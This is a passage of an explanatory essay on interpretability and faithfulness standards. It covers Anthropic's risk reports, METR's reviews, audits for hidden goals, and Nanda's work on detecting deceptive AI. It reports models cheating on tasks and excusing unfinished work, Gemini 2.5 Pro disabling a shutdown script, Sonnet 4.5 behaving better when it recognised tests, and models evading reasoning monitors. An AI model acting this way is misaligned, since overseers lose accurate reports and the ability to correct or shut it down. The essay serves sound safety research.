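Anthropic concludes that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the behaviours it studied, at least in these weaker models. This is a fair summary of the results, but the samples are tiny, and an audit that catches only half of such models would still catch four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Only the first exercise involved extensive work to make the behaviour hard to discover, and hard-to-find behaviour matters most for the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide a goal. All the audited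 models were less capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had not fully repeated the exercises on its best models, though it believes its methods had improved since.

The exercises also provide little evidence about interpretability in particular. Two of them relied on an automated audit of behaviour, and none produced a detection rate for interpretability alone. The later test of activation descriptions is a better guide. In that test, an automated auditor without access to the training data found a planted motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, which is too low for an audit that finds nothing to be reassuring. But the auditor had to identify a specific motive without human help, and several researchers working for weeks might do much better.

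### METR's review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 3 March version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6*, a separate document that makes the same four claims as the sabotage chapter. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with the first, second and fourth claims, but marked itself "uncertain" on the third, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no hidden goals, but was unsure whether Anthropic would have found them if they existed.

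Some of METR's objections concern reasoning text. METR doubted that mathematics is among the areas where unreadable reasoning would help a model most, and suggested that simple reasoning about flattering a user might benefit more from being unreadable. If so, mathematics was the wrong area in which to test for coded reasoning by paraphrasing. METR classed this as a minor issue.

Another problem METR considered significant was that Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason without writing anything down when trained or pushed hard to do so. METR's own preliminary tests suggested that the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes escape monitoring with its reasoning turned off. METR also noticed that Opus 4.6 often wrote reasoning that made excuses for unfinished work, such as calling an incomplete solution "directionally correct".

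None of the listed objections is specifically about the interpretability investigation, but METR wrote that the evidence for the third claim, which included the investigation, was not convincing as a whole. It is hard to tell whether METR found the investigation acceptable or too minor to discuss.

METR's other main objections did not concern interpretability. It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial tests, and wanted to know how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. It also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had missed or failed to explain. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher. Five had at first said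 that such a replacement was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

METR could accept the conclusion despite these doubts because the argument had other support. METR was more confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but it would reveal little about a goal that appears only in rare circumstances or a model waiting for a better opportunity.

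The same pattern had appeared a few months earlier, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic, METR and an internal review team both agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the 2026 review. METR said it had reworded only one minor point at Anthropic's request, and that it hoped to remove such veto rights from future reviews. After Anthropic revised its own document in response to METR's first draft, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) nevertheless advises readers to use its review of the original February version.

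### What changed in August

In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but also that it was much more capable than any earlier model and that people used it with less supervision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally.

In August, Anthropic turned the chapter on sabotage into one on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and reorganised the argument. The model's limited ability to reason without writing things down had been the fourth claim in February, but the August argument began with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This was more cautious than the February report, in which Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be able to hide a misaligned goal. The first limitation Anthropic listed in August was that the models'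 covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

Anthropic also separated the strands of evidence about unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs. It considers such misalignment "very unlikely" overall, but gives each strand a weaker verdict:

| Evidence | How likely this makes severe, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
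| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

This is an improvement, because a critic can now dispute one strand and see how much of the argument remains. But the strands may not be independent. If a model can recognise tests, the alignment assessments of the current model and earlier ones could all be misleading for the same reason. The listed limitations also include the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

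In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the new definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation". A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have). Misalignment can therefore be present even when the output looks harmless. According to the definition, fully understanding a computation might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist.

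The definition makes faithful explanation more important in principle than it was in February. If misalignment is a property of the computation, only an accurate account of the computation could settle whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic lacks tools that can give such an account in general, so it has to infer the answer from behaviour, reasoning text and partial readings of activations.

According to thezvi, the evidence for the first claim is that the models performed poorly on tests of covert skills, such as reasoning without writing it out. He adds that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests and behave differently in them. He finds some reassurance in the descriptions of activations, which can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. He also argues that awareness of being tested would undermine the assessment of a dangerous model much more than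 that of a harmless one. That is a good point, because d is the chance of detecting a model that has a hidden goal, and results from models without one may overestimate it.

In February, Anthropic wrote that it didn't directly train models to make their reasoning look a particular way. It did mention an indirect effect, because Opus 4.6 had learned from transcripts that traced back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. According to thezvi, the August report reveals that Anthropic had exposed reasoning text to grading pressure "quite a lot". A model graded on its reasoning text may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the text weaker evidence. This would most weaken the argument that the models have limited covert abilities, because that argument relies on the text to judge what they can do without it.

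Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, it did so because it had become less certain, although the individual claims would have supported "very low". This is a sensible response when nobody can measure well how reliable the evidence is.

Outside review of the August report was limited at first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, on the internal report alone and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

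### Amodei and Nanda on detecting deception

Interpretability researchers have had larger ambitions for their field than its role in these reports. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, discusses the view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. He cites as an example *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nanda once held this view himself, and also believed that no other path was realistic. He originally wrote his post to refute the stronger claim that interpretability was the only realistic path, then added a correction saying that Amodei's essay didn't explicitly make that claim.

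The intuitive case for interpretability is that developers should examine a model's internal processes because these would be much harder to fake than its behavior. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear and behave perfectly in every test.

Nanda replies that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Even if a model doesn't try to disguise its internal processes, researchers' best tools have errors, and networks may store many concepts in overlapping ways. Researchers might find a deceptive mechanism, but if they don't, they can't easily show that there isn't one. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model to rule it out, or 99, or 99.99.

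One commenter on the post suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied, citing causal scrubbing, that existing explanations account for about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they try to explain. Nanda added that a reconstructed activation can carry information missing from its labels. These replies are convincing for current methods, although the suggestion might work if researchers ever understood that much of a model.

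Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and his main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't think behavioural methods would meet that standard either. He has limited confidence in his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might produce breakthroughs that he can't foresee. His post therefore shows that current research gives little reason to expect Amodei's hope to be fulfilled, but not that it is impossible. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

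Nanda still wants interpretability in a "portfolio of defences", because it may catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of misaligned models and an interpretability investigation misses half. If the misses are independent, the two methods together miss only 10 per cent. If the misaligned models that pass the behavioural tests are also the hardest to understand internally, the two together could miss close to 20 per cent. An interpretability method of modest accuracy can therefore be valuable, but a safety case would need evidence that it fails on different models from the other tests.

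There is some reason to expect that it would. Another commenter noted that companies put much more effort into making a product's outputs seem friendly than researchers put into experimental models. A released model's internals might therefore be a better guide than its outputs, even if outputs had been reliable in the laboratory. That advantage would shrink if developers also trained their models to look good when examined with interpretability tools.

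Anthropic's February report is closer to Nanda's position than to the hope he attributes to Amodei, because it treats interpretability as one source of evidence among several. The two views are compatible in the short term, since Amodei's hope is about what interpretability could become. For the models that companies were already using in 2026, Nanda would probably have turned first to monitoring a model's chain of thought, which he considered a more promising way to supervise early powerful systems. His reason was much the same as the one in METR's scratchpad argument. A commenter who worked on supervising untrusted models disagreed, expecting that the models most in need of supervision might reason in a form people can't read.

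## What the disputes share and why no standard has won

All eight disputes about faithfulness, including the latest one over Anthropic's risk reports, followed a similar course. Researchers offered a kind of explanation, critics found a test it failed, and defenders replied that the test required the wrong thing. No test won general acceptance, but most of the disputes produced a narrower claim that is hard to contest.

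| Case | What researchers claimed | Test used against it | Best reply | Standard that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps on images | The highlighted pixels show why the network chose its answer | Some maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights | On simple pictures, a random network may rightly give a similar map | A map must depend on what the network learned |
| Attention weights | The words with the largest weights drove the answer | Very different weights can give the same answer | The model never computed those other weights | Change something in the model and measure the effect |
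| Deletion scores | Deleting words shows whether a rationale is faithful | Deletion creates abnormal texts, and developers can inflate the scores | The scores can still compare methods on one fixed model | Compare scores only for the same model and the same kind of deletion |
| GPT-2 circuit | 26 attention heads find the indirect object | Quite different circuits also do the task | Different circuits may carry out the same computation | Don't call a circuit the only mechanism, and state the ablation |
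| Patching | A swap with the predicted effect confirms the mechanism | A swap can switch on a dormant pathway | The pathway is a real fact about the network | Support a successful swap with other evidence |
| Chain of thought | The written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer | Models follow hints without mentioning them | On hard tasks, the model has to write the main steps down | Trust the text mainly for reasoning that the model can't do without it |
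| Descriptions of activations | A description that rebuilds the activation is accurate | Descriptions with good scores contain false claims | Descriptions help auditors find planted motives | Treat a description as a hypothesis to test |
| Risk reports | An audit that finds no hidden goal is evidence against one | Nobody knows how often such an audit would miss one | Other evidence supports the same conclusion | Count interpretability as one source of evidence among several |

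Most entries in the last column are minimum requirements or warnings. They help researchers reject bad explanations, but an explanation can satisfy them and still be false.

### Arguments that keep coming back

Some of the critics' best work used controls, which can expose a problem even when nobody knows the right explanation. Random networks produced convincing heat maps in 2018 and convincing labels for sparse autoencoders in 2025. A GPT-2 layer with random weights still contained a direction that changed the model's answer when patched. Explanations taken from a different model helped predictors almost as much as the model's own.

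Critics also produced rival explanations that fitted equally well, such as a heat map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", or a second GPT-2 circuit that had little in common with the first. Defenders usually replied that both explanations could be true. This is possible if the two describe different parts of one process, or the same process in different terms, but not if they predict different behaviour on new inputs.

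Another way to challenge a test is to raise the score without improving the explanation. Blurring a heat map raised scores on retraining tests, and a network that recognised texts with words removed raised scores on ERASER. This can also happen unintentionally, as when Olah's transcoder memorised a common input because that used fewer units.

The tests that make sense also differ from case to case. Attention weights and written reasoning take part in the calculation, so a researcher can alter the explanation itself and see whether the answer changes. A heat map is computed afterwards, so altering it does nothing to the model. A test that is good enough for catching honest mistakes can also be useless against concealment. Someone debugging an image classifier mainly needs protection against mistakes, whereas an auditor may face a developer who has trained a biased model to look unbiased, or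 a model that hides its goals.

### Three choices inside every score

Why did nobody find a test that everyone could accept? Shanklin and colleagues answer that the word "faithful" leaves too much open. They studied scores for heat maps and rationales, and found that anyone who designs one has to make three choices:

- which comparisons to make, meaning which altered inputs to show the model
- how to judge each comparison, for instance by whether the model's confidence falls, or by whether it falls as much as the explanation predicts
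- how to combine the judgements, usually by averaging them but sometimes by calculating a correlation

They rewrote eight published scores in these terms. Comprehensiveness makes only one comparison, with the rationale deleted. A common score for image heat maps uses the same rule but averages over many comparisons, as more and more of the top-ranked regions are removed. The prediction gap on important features ignores the direction of the change. If altering a word makes the model more confident, the change counts for the explanation under this score but against it under comprehensiveness. Both are reasonable, because the word affected the model but didn't support its answer.

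Their proof that such scores conflict uses a model that outputs a score of 20 when its four features, A to D, are all present. Removing A alone lowers that score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. The table compares three explanations that divide the credit differently. It rates them on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, the average squared error in predicting those four drops. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the most credit.

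| Credit given to A, B, C, D | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first predicts every drop exactly but comes last on the other two. Its two top features, A and B, give the model a score of only 1 on their own, and without them C and D still give it 6. The other two rows, divided by 20, are the pair of rationales from the section on deleting words. The rankings differ because the three measures test different claims about the model. More careful measurement wouldn't help, since every number in the table is already exact.

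Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers share one idea of faithfulness and disagree about its details. This is convincing for the scores they consider, but partly because their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out retraining tests and experiments on activations. They mention a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Parcalabescu and Frank wanted something like this when they refused to count consistency between outputs as faithfulness. The two sides in the patching dispute disagreed about whether a dormant pathway is part of the mechanism. In those cases, researchers seem to have different ideas of what faithfulness is, so working out the details of a shared one wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

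### Reasons for refusing a loan

The word "faithful" leaves choices open, but the setting in which an explanation is used may settle them. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach with the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The lender has to give the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short.

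Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons automatically, and the bank applied for a patent. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score each factor causes. The notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

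The result depends on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the cut-off, since the applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes. One of the regulator's examples also compares the applicant with others at or slightly above the passing score. Lending therefore gives good grounds for choosing a profile near the cut-off, and the bank's procedure allows it.

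It helps much less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The short history adds nothing in the half of the possible orders where it comes before heavy credit use and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its average is 2. Heavy credit use also averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore list late payments and enquiries.

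But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't list it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also leave out factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

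Shanklin and colleagues leave the question of interactions open, which shows how little a framework of this kind can decide. Credit notices come with a statute, detailed guidance and a fairly clear purpose, yet an important choice remains unsettled. Someone explaining a language model usually has much less to guide them.

### Would an answer key settle it?

Nobody has a list of the model's real reasons, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the lack of consensus, because disputes have continued even where the whole mechanism can be inspected. Both sides in the patching dispute could work through the three-value toy network by hand, and they still drew opposite conclusions. Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit in their XOR network, and they found more than 45,000 explanations.

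Gaps in a researcher's knowledge matter more when the available data can't distinguish two explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it could represent men. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse would show which is right, but in a large model a researcher may not know which sentences to try.

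More evidence can resolve a dispute of this sort. The two peer-reviewed studies that prompted the call for auditing standards had proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Knowing the correct mechanism in advance would have saved time in that case, but the researchers studying the toy networks had not agreed on what question to answer.

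### Different users, different needs

People also want explanations for different reasons. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Their goals included understanding patterns in data (20 people), increasing trust (20) and debugging (18), while only three mentioned regulation. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

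A faithful explanation can fail to help any of these people. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

How much faithfulness a user needs also depends on whether the explanation will be checked. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-running split between researchers who think only specially designed models can be explained and those who try to explain any finished model. It suggests that the two approaches may suit different needs. In drug discovery, an explanation provides a hypothesis that is then tested in the laboratory, so an unfaithful explanation wastes some time. In a critical application with no such check, it could do serious harm.

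Differences in purpose explain some of the disputes. Wu and colleagues' view of patching makes sense for controlling a model, and Makelov and colleagues' view makes sense for describing how it normally works. But people with a common purpose can also disagree about what the evidence proves. Jain and Wallace wanted much the same thing from attention as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, and METR and Anthropic were both trying to estimate the risk from the same model.

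### Two communities and their habits

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, add a historical explanation. (Wiegreffe had defended attention weights in 2019.) Researchers in natural-language processing began publishing analyses of neural language models around 2016, and their main workshop began in 2018. A separate community grew out of research on image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from heat maps, which were attracting growing scepticism. When that community turned to language models in 2021, others in the field were already pursuing similar goals.

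The newcomers often came from outside academic language research, and many worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Language researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools, but many newcomers had not known that the language research community existed.

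Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community has repeated the older one's debates, including those about correlation and causation and about how powerful a mapping between a network and an explanation should be allowed to be. Language researchers knew by 2019 that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, researchers were making the same point about sparse autoencoders. Popular guides to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily have missed the earlier work.

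This history better explains why the arguments recurred than why researchers disagreed. The attention dispute took place almost entirely among natural language processing researchers, who went to the same conferences and read the same papers.

Incentives within each community probably matter too. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 56 per cent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and only 11 per cent as containing a formal definition of their goal. The model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of 25 answers, so the figures are rough, but the gap between methods and definitions is far too large to be an error. Users don't correct this imbalance. More than half of the surveyed practitioners chose a method because it was easy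 to use or well documented, and 29.4 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

A causal claim, such as "this circuit produces the answer", follows from an experiment only under certain assumptions. In May 2026, Lin and Liu reported an audit of whether ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods stated these assumptions. None had a section setting them out, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, without separately explaining why that score would identify the cause.

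The audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers, coded by one person, so it can't show how common the problem is. In a follow-up of 30 papers, two coders again recorded no section on assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't be expected. The lack of a section also doesn't prove that the researchers ignored the issue. The original study of the GPT-2 circuit, one of the ten papers, reported a failed test of completeness.

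### Definitions first or tasks first

Reformers disagree most sharply about where to start. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put definitions and evaluation methods ahead of new techniques. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness in a way that matches the goal, names a real use and evaluates the method in that use. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that rising benchmark accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks.

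Definitions help, but they don't settle which explanation is faithful. The axioms proposed in 2017 were precise and mostly sensible, yet two methods that satisfied all of them gave different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal retrospective on the same project, Srinivas (2026) hopes for a shared challenge that would do for interpretability what ImageNet did for computer vision. Such a challenge would concentrate effort, but it would also encourage researchers to optimise for its scoring, as happened with ERASER.

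In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead measure its progress with "proxy tasks", which stand in for a real safety problem and give objective feedback. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and a second team tries to discover it. Success requires some understanding of the model, and the experimenters know the right answer.

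The team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing what a given level of error meant. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false.

Some questions about a model's behavior can be answered without special tools or access to its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is decent evidence that the model was confused rather than motivated by a desire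 to survive, at least in this setting.

The team's favourite example is less clear-cut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This was useful because it showed that the original result was unreliable. But there is no known true rate to compare the 8 per cent with, and changing the activations might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour.

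Critics worry about what the approach leaves out. A commenter on the announcement objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that researchers who demand practical benefits may miss the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that whenever researchers pursue both understanding and a measurable task, the task will crowd out understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, and it warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss every strategic lie.

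The pragmatic test is the best of these proposals for choosing between tools, because a method can clearly fail it. It doesn't define faithfulness and isn't meant to. A tool that finds planted goals may work for reasons that don't carry over to goals nobody planted.

### Rules for reporting and reviewing

Other reforms would work with either starting point. Lin and Liu ask anyone who makes a causal claim to say so, explain what in the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and state how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow the idea from economics, where such rules made it easier to see what people were disagreeing about, though they didn't end disputes about cause and effect. The patching dispute might have been shorter if the first papers had stated that the method assumes no dormant pathways. Disclosing assumptions takes little effort,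 and it leaves readers to decide whether they are believable.

Lan and colleagues go further and propose shared guidelines for auditors. An auditor would check, for instance, that researchers had run their method on a random model, tried it on a random sample of data as well as their best examples, and reported the cases where it failed. The guidelines would develop from a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and social media. Biologists have a comparable standard for reporting gene-expression experiments.

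Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. For example, a program that outputs pure noise would pass the random-network test. Still, following their guidelines would have exposed several of the mistakes in this history earlier.

### Judging explanations as scientific theories

Disclosure and checklists don't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both survive. For that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make a theory more likely to be true, and define many of them mathematically. An explanation is fruitful if it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when it was proposed. It is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its fit by more than the edit adds in complexity. They count usefulness on practical tasks as one kind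 of fruitfulness, which makes the DeepMind team's test one criterion among many.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that no complete list of sufficient criteria is possible. Their own list includes three measures of simplicity, based on the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They acknowledge that these measures may rank explanations differently, so researchers still have to choose between them, as they do with sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

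Lee and colleagues ask for less, requiring only that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that researchers could use interpretability alongside benchmarks to evaluate models. They argue that many current claims fall short because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on some inputs but fails on similar ones. Prediction is the most valuable of these requirements because it would distinguish between the two accounts of the Spanish translation neuron and expose a circuit that matches the model only on the sentences used to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* had argued for a similar position from statistics, asking researchers to fix their questions in advance and report their uncertainty.

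### The case for several standards

Perhaps no single standard needs to win. A heat map, a circuit and a paragraph of reasoning amount to different claims, so one test is unlikely to suit them all. Even for a single rationale, people sometimes need to know whether it is sufficient and sometimes whether it is comprehensive. Shanklin and colleagues consider this variety normal, provided that whoever picks a test can justify it for the setting. Madsen and colleagues point to the old debate over whether light consists of particles or waves, in which each side was partly right.

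This is the most reasonable view of the present evidence, but when every group uses its own test, results don't accumulate. Srinivas isn't sure whether the field has made meaningful progress, and without common tests it is hard to show that it has.

The more serious problem is that the person offering an explanation can choose the test. Each of the three explanations in Shanklin and colleagues' proof comes first on one measure, so a company could defend whichever it preferred by citing a published measure. A lender could do the same with its reference profile. To prevent this, somebody without a stake in the result would have to choose the test before seeing the explanations, and the company would also have to report the tests it failed. Credit regulators could do this for loan refusals. For AI systems more generally, the wording that Mahale quotes from the European Union's AI Act calls for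 providers to describe a system's "general logic" but doesn't specify how anyone should check the description.
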